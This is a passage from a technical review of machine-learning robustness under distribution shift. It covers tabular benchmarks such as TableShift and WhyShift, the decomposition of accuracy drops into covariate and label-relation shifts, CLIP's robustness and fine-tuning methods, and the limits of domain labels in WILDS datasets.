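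TableShift's income task trains on nine census regions and tests on New England. Its gap of 1.3 points is far below the 10.3 points that Liu and colleagues measured between California and Puerto Rico with the same survey. Puerto Rico is one of TableShift's nine training regions, and New England is probably much more like the rest of the country than Puerto Rico is. The size of the gap therefore depends mostly on which places the benchmark builder picks.

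### The gap tracks the labels

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 kinds of model, including tree-based models, neural networks designed for tables, and methods for distribution shift such as DANN, IRM, CORAL and Group DRO. They tuned each one for 100 trials and chose settings on in-distribution validation data.

The gap was larger where the share of positive labels changed more between training and test (a correlation of 0.71). The four tasks where this share changed most are also the first four in the table. For the loan task, the change follows almost directly from the split, because the domains are levels of estimated risk and riskier borrowers repay less often. That task also has only 2,220 training rows and 6,914 OOD test rows, according to *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* (2026).

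A change in labels can produce a gap without any loss of skill. If 90% of the training labels and 50% of the test labels are "no", a model that always answers "no" falls from 90% to 50% accuracy, though it had learnt nothing to lose. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues compare the transferred model $f_P$ with the best model of the same type for the test distribution Q:

$$\text{relative regret} = \frac{E_Q[\ell(f_P(X), Y)]}{\min_f E_Q[\ell(f(X), Y)]} - 1$$

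They trained models on the largest demographic group and tested them on the smallest in each of five common tables, including the telephone health survey that TableShift uses for diabetes. The regret was small in all five. The 4.5-point gap on diabetes may therefore come largely from a group whose diagnoses are harder for any model to predict, though the two studies define the groups differently.

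Across all tasks and models in TableShift, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy (a correlation of 0.81). ID accuracy and the change in label distribution together explained 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. Gardner and colleagues compare this trend with accuracy on the line, but it pools 15 tasks, whereas Miller and colleagues fitted a separate line for each pair of distributions. Because some tasks are easier than others on both test sets, pooling would produce such a trend even if the best ID model were never the best OOD model on any single task.

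*TabMF* (2026) measures how far apart two datasets are by training a network to summarize each one as a list of numbers. On nine TableShift tasks, the distance between the ID and OOD summaries had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the published drop in accuracy. This is encouraging, but nine tasks are too few to show that the distance can reliably forecast a drop.

### Why the same row can mean different things

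Let u be something that affects the label but has no column in the table. The relation of label to input is then an average over u:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_u P(y \mid x, u)\,P(u \mid x)$$

Suppose that everywhere, a teacher with a degree earns more than 50,000 dollars with probability 0.8 if she speaks English well and 0.3 otherwise, but the table doesn't record how well she speaks it. In a place where 90% of such teachers speak English well, the probability for her row is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Where 20% do, it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. The correct prediction for the same row changes from "yes" to "no", although the effect of English is the same in both places.

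Liu and colleagues tested this with real data. Between California and Puerto Rico, the relation between the columns and income differed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. They suspected language was the reason, so they added a column for English proficiency from the survey, and the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The same column brought no significant improvement for the shift from California to South Dakota, so a developer has to know what differs between two particular places before choosing what to record.

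### Splitting a drop into its parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a way to calculate how much of a drop comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation. Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution. $R_P(x)$ is the model's expected loss on input x when labels follow P, and $R_Q(x)$ is the same when labels follow Q. To compare the two only on inputs likely in both places, the method uses a shared distribution S:

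$$E_Q[R_Q] - E_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\big(E_S[R_P] - E_P[R_P]\big)}_{\text{X-shift, P to S}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{Y|X-shift}} + \underbrace{\big(E_Q[R_Q] - E_S[R_Q]\big)}_{\text{X-shift, S to Q}}$$

The equation holds for any S because the right-hand side adds and subtracts the same terms. Cai and colleagues choose a density for S proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which is high only where both $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are high.

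Suppose a table contains only office workers and farm workers, and the loss is the error rate:

| | Office workers | Farm workers | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share under P | 80% | 20% | |
| Share under Q | 40% | 60% | |
| Share under S | 64% | 36% | |
| Error with labels from P | 10% | 30% | 14.0% under P, 17.2% under S |
| Error with labels from Q | 15% | 45% | 25.8% under S, 33.0% under Q |

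The error rises by 19.0 points, from 14.0% to 33.0%. The first term contributes 17.2 − 14.0 = 3.2 points, the second 25.8 − 17.2 = 8.6 and the third 33.0 − 25.8 = 7.2. The second term is the Y|X-shift, which therefore accounts for 45% of the increase.

Each part suggests a different remedy. If the first is large, the new place has more of the people the model already found difficult, and giving them more weight in training may help. If the second is large, the remedy is to collect new labels or add new columns. If the third is large, it is to collect data on kinds of people who were rare or absent in training.

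The exact percentage depends on how the gap is divided. The Y|X part of the example would be 7.0 points if averaged over the inputs of P instead of S, and 11.0 if averaged over those of Q. The third term also includes some of the change in Y|X, because it uses the error rates under Q. With the error rates under P, it would be 4.8 points instead of 7.2. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary, and report that other reasonable choices of S led to similar conclusions.

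Real tables have too many columns to list every kind of row, so the method trains a classifier to predict whether a row comes from P or Q. It gives the most weight to rows that the classifier can't confidently assign to either.

### WhyShift

Liu and colleagues applied this decomposition in WhyShift, a benchmark built from three census tasks and records of taxi rides and US traffic accidents. They trained more than 86,000 model configurations in total, including 22 algorithms with 200 settings each on seven selected shifts. The last column below shows how well a straight line fitted to all these models' accuracies predicts accuracy in the new place from accuracy in the old one.

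| Task | Shift | Drop (points) | Due to Y\|X-shift | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
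| Public insurance, New York | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, California | Mostly young to mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Y|X-shift, a change in how the label depends on the features, causes most of the performance drop in all five shifts between places. It causes little of the drop in the one shift between years and none in the last shift, which Liu and colleagues created by resampling people of different ages from one state. Source and target performance have a strong linear relationship only in these last two shifts. Under Y|X-shift, a model that does better on the source data is therefore not reliably better on the target data, and the ranking of algorithms changes from one shift to the next.

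They report that Y|X-shift was the main cause in 80% of 169 pairs of domains, or 87% according to another passage. They describe the 169 as pairs with a performance drop above 8 points, but their six natural settings have 169 possible test domains in total, so it is unclear whether mild shifts are included. A larger study, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), decomposed the drops for all 7,650 ordered pairs of states across the three census tasks and also found mainly Y|X-shifts. The two studies share some researchers, the census data and the method, so tables from medicine or finance could behave differently.

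In TableShift, by contrast, Gardner and colleagues found a 0.99 correlation between changes in the models' predictions and changes in the inputs, and suggested that covariate shift may cause the drops in accuracy that changes in the labels don't explain. But a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so this correlation would be high even if every drop in accuracy came from a Y|X-shift.

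### Why ordinary training holds up

In each of these collections, specialized methods do not consistently beat ordinary training. In TableShift, the methods for distribution shift narrowed the gap by lowering ID accuracy, not by raising OOD accuracy. In WhyShift, methods for imbalanced data and fairness did about as well as the XGBoost models they build on, and the performance of distributionally robust methods varied greatly with their settings. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a third collection, Wild-Tab, in which models predict quantities instead of classes on three large tables. None of the ten specialized techniques tested on Wild-Tab consistently beat ERM.

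Tree-based models were the strongest ordinary models in TableShift and had good test accuracy in six of WhyShift's seven settings. They lost about as much accuracy under the shifts as other models, so their advantage comes from fitting the training distribution better. On Wild-Tab they had no advantage over neural networks.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute ERM's good results to hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable affects both the columns and the label and is distributed differently in each place. Invariance methods such as IRM need a relation between the recorded columns and the label that predicts well and is the same everywhere, and with a hidden confounder there may be none. It is then better to learn what holds in each place and to keep any column that gives a clue to the unrecorded variable, even if that column has no effect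 on the label.

Their theory measures success by the mutual information I between the label Y and the prediction Ŷ, which is how much knowing one tells about the other. Let φ(X) be the features that the model computes from a row and E the place it comes from. If the columns are either all causes or all effects of the label, they derive

$$I(Y; \hat Y) = I(\varphi(X); Y \mid E) - I(\varphi(X); Y \mid \hat Y)$$

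The first term measures the information the features carry about the label within each place, and the second measures the information in the features that the prediction does not use. No term rewards features for being the same everywhere.

Nastl and Hardt found that on 16 tables, models given all columns did better on both ID and OOD data than models restricted to likely causes of the label. Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on TableShift tasks. XGBoost's average OOD accuracy was 69.9% with only clear causes, 76.7% with arguable causes added and 77.0% with every column. The remaining columns thus added only 0.3 points for XGBoost, and a plain neural network lost half a point when given them, so the results are weak support for the value of non-causal columns.

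Their evidence that real tables contain hidden confounders is weaker still. They estimated four types of shift on eight TableShift tasks, found all four in every task, and took this as a sign of confounding. But states with different eligibility rules for food stamps would also show all four, without any hidden common cause. At least some of the estimates must also be wrong, because Y|X-shift is about 2 on seven of the tasks and a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit of information. Hidden confounding remains a plausible explanation of why invariance methods fail on tables, but these measurements don't confirm it.

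### A few labels from the new place

If developers can't record the missing variable, they can still collect labels where the model will be used. Liu and colleagues added labelled records for 250 people from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data. Choosing these people from the group with the largest Y|X-shift improved accuracy more than choosing them at random.

Zeng and colleagues tried to use fewer labelled rows. They wrote out each row as text, in sentences of the form "The [column] is [value]", and used a language model to turn the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They trained a small neural network for the task on 20,000 embedded rows from one state, then trained it further on 32 labelled rows from another. The idea is that the language model's training text contains background knowledge about occupations and places that the table lacks.

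They scored the results with macro F1 and focused on the 500 pairs of states with the strongest Y|X-shifts in each task. Embeddings alone raised the small network's score by 2.4 points on income and 9.9 on moving house, but lowered it on public insurance. Training on the 32 labels added 5.4 points on public insurance, putting the network 2.2 points above XGBoost. Over all 2,550 pairs for that task, the labels added only 1.2 points on average, so they helped more where the relation between X and Y had changed most.

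The method needs more than the 32 labels used for further training, because every model in the study, including XGBoost, also used 32 labelled rows from the new state to choose its settings. When Zeng and colleagues used all 64 labels to choose settings, the result on income was almost as good as with further training. Further training was clearly better on the other two tasks.

### Tables that change over time

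Helli and colleagues adapted TabPFN to handle shifts over time. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on artificial tables. It takes a whole training table as input and predicts the labels of new rows in a single pass, without further training. In the adapted version, each artificial table comes from a random causal model, a set of variables that influence each other, and a second random model changes some of those influences from one period to the next. After pretraining on about 31 million such tables, the network can extend a trend from a new table's training years into later ones.

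They tested it on 18 small datasets, 8 of them artificial. On the artificial ones, OOD accuracy rose from 66.5% for the best competitor to 75.4%. On the ten real ones, it rose from 71.2% to 73.6%, and AUC from 0.820 to 0.822, which is within the uncertainty of the results. Calibration error on the real datasets improved more clearly, falling from 0.083 to 0.062. Much of the overall gain reported in the abstract, from 68.8% to 74.4%, therefore comes from artificial drifts that resemble the ones used in pretraining.

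A network that extends trends also can't be expected to predict a sudden break in them. One of the 14 datasets in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) covers a Portuguese bank's sales calls before and after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, when interest rates and consumer confidence changed abruptly.

### Columns that disappear

Sometimes a column present in training is missing when people use the model, for example because a sensor has failed. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) call this a feature shift in *TabFSBench* and test it on 12 tasks. They delete columns from the test data one at a time, starting with the most relevant, starting with the least relevant, or in random order. They fill each gap with the column's training average, or with its most frequent training value if it holds categories. These synthetic deletions differ from real failures, which rarely affect every row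 at once and may be related to the label, as when a hospital omits a test for patients who seem healthy.

Performance fell roughly in proportion to how strongly the deleted columns correlated with the label. On two-class tasks, LightGBM lost 6.5% of its accuracy with a fifth of the columns gone and 35.3% with all of them gone. NODE, a neural network for tables, lost 0.9% and 17.9%. The smaller loss doesn't make NODE the better choice, because once every column holds its average, a model gives every row the same answer, and its loss depends mainly on its original accuracy and which answer it gives.

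## How large pretrained models score on these benchmarks

Most of the image models described so far were trained from scratch or from ImageNet weights. Since 2021, many developers have instead started from models pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. The best-studied example is CLIP, which OpenAI released that year.

### Classifying images without labelled examples

CLIP consists of an image encoder f and a text encoder g, two networks that turn an image or a sentence into an embedding of the same length. In pretraining, the loss is low when the embedding of each image is closer to that of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. A developer can then classify images without any labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot use:

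1. Write a sentence $t_c$ for each class c, such as "a photo of a dog", and compute its embedding.
2. Compute the embedding of the image x.
3. Choose the class whose sentence is most similar to the image:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{c}\; f(x)\cdot g(t_c)$$

*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a mid-sized CLIP model scores 68.3% zero-shot on ImageNet and 61.9% on ImageNetV2. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNet-trained models predicts 55.6% on ImageNetV2 for a model with that ImageNet accuracy. CLIP's effective robustness is therefore about 6 points, compared with the 2.1 points that Taori and colleagues found for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes.

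The difference is larger on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. CLIP is weaker than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, yet it scores 50.0% on ImageNet-A, where weaker ImageNet-trained networks score close to zero. Some of this advantage comes from how the images were chosen, since the test is easier for a model that makes different mistakes from a ResNet-50. CLIP scores 77.7% on the renditions in ImageNet-R, which is higher than its ImageNet score, partly because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes.

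In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues found that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the mix of images it was trained on, and that the number of images, the captions and the contrastive loss mattered little. They did not say which property of the mix was responsible.

### Training CLIP on photographs alone

One candidate is that the web contains plenty of sketches and paintings, so CLIP has already seen the styles it is tested on. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by removing them from the training data:

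1. Start from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and remove near-duplicates. About 200 million images remain.
2. Label 19,000 of them by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images that keep fine texture, such as photographs, count as natural. Those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches and clip art, count as renditions.
3. Train classifiers on 13,000 of these labels, and accept an image only at a confidence where 98% of the accepted validation images are correct.
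4. Apply the classifiers to the whole collection. This gives LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.
5. Remove misplaced images from the test sets in the same way. In ImageNet-R and four of the DomainNet domains, at least 5% of the images belonged to the opposite type.

The strict threshold leaves almost two thirds of the collection unassigned and still accepts some images wrongly. If 2% of the images in LAION-Natural are such errors, about a million of them are not natural.

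Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained the same CLIP network from scratch on four sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions:

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
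| Random sample of the collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Models trained without renditions are less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them, but about equally accurate on natural images. The random sample contains only about 4.5 million clear renditions but does almost as well as the set with 13 million, so a modest share seems to be enough. Many of the sample's ambiguous images have some rendition elements, which may help.

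Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP trained on one domain generalizes about as poorly as ImageNet-trained models, but this holds only for renditions. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, CLIP trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on the full mix, so sketches in the training data can't explain its lead on unusual photographs. The variety of photographs on the web is a more likely reason.

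The networks in this experiment are weak, with about 40% accuracy on natural images. The loss on renditions was about the same for every training set from 4 million to 57 million images. The evidence so far therefore suggests that larger networks may not transfer better from photographs to sketches.

Natural images help a little with renditions. The more natural images a training set contained, the fewer renditions the network needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The recommended ratio in the paper's text for the best balance between the two kinds of test is one to three natural images per rendition, but a figure caption gives the reverse ratio.

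### Test domains that are already in the training data

Researchers distinguish sample contamination, where the training data contain the test images or near copies, from domain contamination, where they contain other images of the same type. An earlier study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images very similar to the test sets from the training data, and CLIP still did well, which seemed to show real generalization. But according to the new classifiers, at least 6.4% of that pruned collection, more than ten million images, were still renditions.

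Koh and colleagues treat training data as a mixture of domains, and domain generalization requires that the test domain be absent from that mixture. But renditions make up at least 8% of CLIP's training data, though they are less common than photographs. For such a model, ImageNet-Sketch, PACS and DomainNet are therefore closer to subpopulation shifts.

Few groups can retrain a full-size CLIP without a given domain. Son and colleagues instead tried to make an existing one forget DomainNet. They trained it until a classifier could not tell its features for DomainNet images from its features for random noise, while also training it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Compared with a model given only the ordinary training, accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points on the six DomainNet domains and by 3 points on ImageNet. This is weaker evidence than training from scratch, because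 forcing features to look like noise may damage abilities that a model trained without sketches would still have.

They also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, tested it on 33 other datasets and scored how unfamiliar each was relative to ImageNet. Accuracy tended to be lower on less familiar datasets, with a correlation of −0.76 between accuracy and the unfamiliarity score. The score combines the unfamiliarity of the images with that of the class names. The image part alone had a correlation of only −0.10 with accuracy, compared with −0.61 for the class names, so most of the difficulty in this test seems to come from new classes.

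### Why fine-tuning can lower OOD accuracy

Zero-shot accuracy is often too low for practical use, so developers train CLIP further on labelled examples of their task. Suzuki and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on ImageNet:

| Test set | Zero-shot | Ordinary fine-tuning | LP-FT | FLYP | DiVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 68.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 72.1 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
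| ImageNet-R | 77.7 | 66.1 | 73.5 | 71.5 | 77.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.0 | 37.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 54.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 46.1 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 52.9 |
| ObjectNet | 55.4 | 53.3 | 58.2 | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| OOD average | 58.7 | 54.9 | 60.3 | 59.5 | 63.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP on ImageNet raised accuracy by 13 points on ImageNet and by 9 on ImageNetV2, whose images are much like ImageNet's, but lowered it by about 12 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The training loss depends only on ImageNet's photographs, so it rewards any feature that separates them and does nothing to preserve what CLIP had learned about paintings or about classes outside ImageNet. Average zero-shot accuracy on ten other datasets fell from 66.0% to 35.7%, and on a collection of flowers it fell from 71.0% to 16.0%.

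Even on ImageNetV2, where fine-tuning raised accuracy, it lowered effective robustness from 6 points to about 1, measured against the same line as before.

LP-FT trains a new last layer first, then the whole network. The initial predictions of a new last layer are almost all wrong, and ordinary fine-tuning passes those errors back into the encoder. FLYP keeps the contrastive loss from pretraining and uses the class sentences as captions, so it trains the text encoder along with the image encoder. Both methods had higher OOD averages than ordinary fine-tuning.

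On the two WILDS datasets in the same study, ordinary fine-tuning raised OOD scores as well. The scores are macro F1 for iWildCam. For FMoW they are accuracy over all regions (ID) and in the worst region (OOD):

| Model | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.2 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| FLYP | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |
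| DiVE | 53.1 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 42.3 |

Zero-shot CLIP performs so poorly on these tasks that fine-tuning can hardly make it worse. Whether fine-tuning hurts performance under a shift therefore depends on how well the pretrained model already did on the shifted data.

### Averaging weights

Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple remedy in 2022, called WiSE-FT. It averages each weight of the pretrained network with the same weight of the fine-tuned one:

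$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The averaged model is the zero-shot model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. It is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either of the two. Suzuki and colleagues note that averaging can improve both OOD and zero-shot accuracy, and that developers can combine it with their own method.

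WiSE-FT helps less where the zero-shot model is weak. On iWildCam and FMoW, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that WiSE-FT had strong ID results but smaller OOD gains. The best values of α were 0.8 and 0.9, which put most of the weight on the fine-tuned model. The paper's own method had the best OOD scores on both datasets, but a plain penalty on squared distance matched it on FMoW.

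### Moving all embeddings together

DiVE, a method by Suzuki and colleagues, regularizes fine-tuning by adding a penalty to the training loss. The idea is that CLIP's knowledge lies in the relative positions of its embeddings. If fine-tuning shifts every embedding by the same vector m, the difference between any two stays the same, because (a + m) − (b + m) = a − b.

DiVE therefore runs three million captioned web images through both the original and the changing network. For each image and each caption it computes the difference vector, which is the new embedding minus the old one. One penalty, $L_{\text{avg}}$, pulls every difference vector towards their running average. A second, $L_{\text{pair}}$, pulls the difference vector of each image towards that of its caption. The total loss is

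$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{avg}} + L_{\text{pair}})$$

To check that this works, Suzuki and colleagues correlated the distances between embeddings before and after fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.83 for FLYP and 0.98 for DiVE. A stricter method, which forces image embeddings to stay where they were, averaged 60.7% out of distribution on the ImageNet variants, compared with 63.2% for DiVE.

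DiVE scored 8.3 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the ImageNet variants, 2.2 higher on iWildCam and 3.1 higher on FMoW. Its 77.3% on ImageNet-R was slightly below zero-shot CLIP's score, but it beat zero-shot CLIP by 4.6 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Suzuki and colleagues chose λ using the same ImageNet validation images they used to measure the in-distribution score, so that score may be slightly too high.

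How well methods like this work may depend on the network's architecture, and DiVE's main results cover only one, the vision transformer, in two sizes. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* that earlier penalties on changes in weights, features or outputs did not consistently protect OOD accuracy across CLIP architectures. They instead penalize changes in the model's predictions on altered copies of the training images.

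Pretraining has raised scores on iWildCam without closing the gap between familiar and new cameras. The 2021 ERM baseline scored 47.0 on familiar cameras and 31.0 on new ones. DiVE scores 53.1 and 37.2, so the gap is still about 16 points. On FMoW, worst-region accuracy rose from 32.3% to 42.3%.

### Camera traps, tissue slides and crops

The scores of a model without any training on the task give a rough measure of how much harder the OOD data are, as on the text benchmark BOSS. The Terra Incognita camera-trap photographs have one test set from the training locations and one from other locations. According to *WildIng*, zero-shot CLIP scored 39.1% on the first and 34.7% on the second, while a classifier trained on CLIP's features at the training locations scored 78.1% and 67.2%. So perhaps 4 of the 11 points the classifier lost are due to harder images at the new locations.

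Training a model on photographs from one place can lower its accuracy in another. CLIP with a small added network, trained on photographs from the Serengeti, reached 84.8% there but 16.2% at the new American locations, less than half the zero-shot score. The species also differ between the two continents, so the change of place is not the only cause of the drop.

Models built for biology do not reliably handle distribution shift either. *WildIng* reports 14.5% on the new locations for BioCLIP, a CLIP model trained on labelled pictures of organisms. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.0% for BioCLIP on camera-trap images with 96 species to choose from. The class names may explain part of the difference, since BioCLIP learned from taxonomic names and camera-trap labels are often less precise.

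Zhou and colleagues compared BioCLIP with four small vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text and could run on a device in the field. The table shows the accuracy of BioCLIP and the best of the four on 200 clear photographs from the nature website iNaturalist and 200 camera-trap images:

| Model | Clear photographs | Camera traps | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
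| BioCLIP | 89.0 | 71.0 | 18.0 (10.4 to 25.6) |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 56.5 | 34.2 | 22.3 (16.8 to 27.8) |

The paper attributes the gaps to poor image quality, because the scores of a specialist model and a general model drop by about the same amount. It acknowledges that the intervals are too wide to show that the drops are equal. BioCLIP's training data probably also include iNaturalist photographs, which would raise its score on the clear images and widen its gap.

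On FMoW's satellite images, the zero-shot score in the worst region is 18.7%, compared with 32.3% for the 2021 baseline, a much smaller network trained on the task.

Most evidence on tissue slides comes from outside WILDS. In *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (2025), GPT-5 classified whole slides into 30 cancer diagnoses with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) of 32.3%, well above that of chat models trained on pathology but far too low for clinical use. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) uses the WILDS version of Camelyon17 with a CLIP model specialized in pathology. It treats three hospitals that share a scanner type as the reference and the other two as shifted, to study how a hospital could notice that a model is getting worse.

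Zero-shot classification is poorly suited to the cell images in RxRx1 because the classes are genetic treatments, and a treatment's name gives a text encoder little information about how the cells will look.

Fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled images can matter more than the size of the model. *BananaVLM* (2026) tested five Gemini models on diseases of banana plants, and all five did worse on the OOD images than on the ID images. The best ID score was 42.4%, and the best OOD score, from a different model, was 23.9%. A model fine-tuned on about 800 labelled images scored 92.2% on the ID images and 83.3% on the OOD images. The study did not train the Gemini models on the ID images, so their drop suggests that the OOD images are harder for any model.

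### Current vision-language models on WILDS

In *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available general-purpose vision-language model, on 13 datasets, including Terra Incognita and two from WILDS, FMoW and Camelyon17. The model chose from a list of classes and gave a confidence score and a reason.

Daily request limits kept the samples to about 180 or 1,800 images per dataset. With 180 images, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and FMoW's 62 classes get about three images each. Han and colleagues also added 180 images per dataset that CLIP had misclassified, so any comparison with CLIP on those images is biased against CLIP. Results on their samples therefore can't replace results on the official WILDS test sets and metrics.

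A search for 2026 results found no scores for current general-purpose vision-language models on the official WILDS splits, although such scores may exist.

### Solved by scale, or no longer a test?

There is a good case that scale has solved the problem of shifts in image style. The zero-shot CLIP model that Son and colleagues used averages 51.8% over the six DomainNet domains without any training on DomainNet, while ERM with a ResNet-50 reached 41.2% in DomainBed after training on five of the six. On the ImageNet variants, the zero-shot out-of-distribution average rises from 58.7% for the mid-sized CLIP model to 70.9% for a larger one. Language models have also narrowed the gap between sources of text in sentiment analysis. The image models have seen sketches before, but that doesn't matter to a developer who needs to classify sketches.

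The results may instead mean that these tests no longer measure generalization to new domains. The experiment with photographs and renditions strongly supports this reading for image styles, since removing the renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half.

The two readings imply the same thing about sketches but different things about data that is rare on the web, where the first reading has much less support. Fine-tuned CLIP models still score 13 to 17 points lower on images from new cameras in iWildCam, and the best FMoW score for the worst region is 42.3%. These CLIP models are much smaller than current general-purpose models, which might do better. But the WILDS images have been public since 2020 or 2021, so a high score from a current model could also reflect memorization, as on the older text benchmarks.

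## What domain labels leave out

A domain label records where data came from, but not what is different there or which difference makes a model fail.

In GlobalWheat, for example, the domain label is the imaging session, and a new session usually brings a different field, camera, growth stage and light all at once. The 18 training sessions are too few to separate these four factors. Even if each factor had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations, or about one session per combination. It is therefore impossible to tell how much each factor contributed to the 13.7-point gap that Koh and colleagues measured, and a farm can't use the score to decide whether to buy the same camera as the training sites.

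Domain labels also don't capture variation within a domain. Each iWildCam camera is one domain, but Jeon and colleagues found that the species and background at a single camera can change from one interval to the next.

### Hospitals or patients

The same data can be divided into domains in more than one sensible way. WILDS uses the five hospitals in Camelyon17 as domains. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) uses the 43 patients instead, with 20 chosen at random for training and 20 others for testing. If each hospital contributed about the same number of patients, there is about a 99% chance that the training set includes all five hospitals.

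Splitting the data by patient instead of by hospital tests the detector on new patients from hospitals in its training data. The training data then includes the differences in staining between hospitals, which are the likely main cause of the performance drop in WILDS. This test suits a hospital that trains a detector on its own patients, but a company that sells a detector to other hospitals needs the WILDS split, which tests on hospitals left out of training.

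Tsibulsky and colleagues also change the scoring. For each patient, they compute the share of tumour squares and the share of normal squares that the model classifies correctly, and use the lower of the two as the score. With ERM, the median patient scored 93%, but only 63% of the test patients reached the 90% target. Neither figure is comparable with the 70.3% accuracy in WILDS, because the metric is different and the network started from pretrained weights, which help a great deal on this dataset.

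The model thus fell short on more than a third of the patients, even though most of the hospitals were in its training data. Averaging results by hospital would hide this. The share is imprecise because, with 20 test patients, its standard error is about 11 points.

Tsibulsky and colleagues try to reach the target by letting the model answer "tumour", "normal" or both:

| Method | Median patient | Patients at 90% or more | Answers per square |
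|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93% | 63% | 1.00 |
| SET-COVER | 96% | 71% | 1.05 |
| Robust conformal | 98% | 93% | 1.79 |

SET-COVER trains the network to meet the target for every training patient with as few answers as possible. Its lead over ERM is within the noise. The robust conformal method finds the confidence threshold at which the model would meet the target for each training patient, then gives every answer that passes at least one of these thresholds. It reaches the target for nearly every patient but answers "both" for most squares, which leaves the decision to the pathologist.

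### Groups that nobody labelled

Patients at least have identifiers. Many groups inside a domain have no label at all, so some researchers infer them from the behaviour of a model. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, do this for multiple-choice benchmarks of language models:

1. For each question, record the probabilities that the model gives to possible words of the answer.
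2. Call two questions similar if these probabilities are similar.
3. Sort the questions into 2 to 20 clusters, and choose the number that separates the clusters best.
4. Measure the model's accuracy in each cluster.

They then summarize how evenly the accuracy is spread in one number, HARMONY. If cluster i holds a share $w_i$ of the questions and has accuracy $a_i$, and μ is the overall accuracy, then

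$$p_i \propto w_i \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right), \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

Here k is the number of clusters and b is a scale that grows with the spread of the accuracies. H is 1 if all clusters are equally large and equally accurate, and close to 0 if one cluster dominates.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested the method on questions from four known subjects, and its estimates closely followed the true values. They then applied it to 19 benchmarks and 36 models. Removing questions that were too similar to others hardly changed accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often changed it significantly on the medical benchmark PubMedQA. However, they removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY, so larger changes on those benchmarks are partly to be expected.

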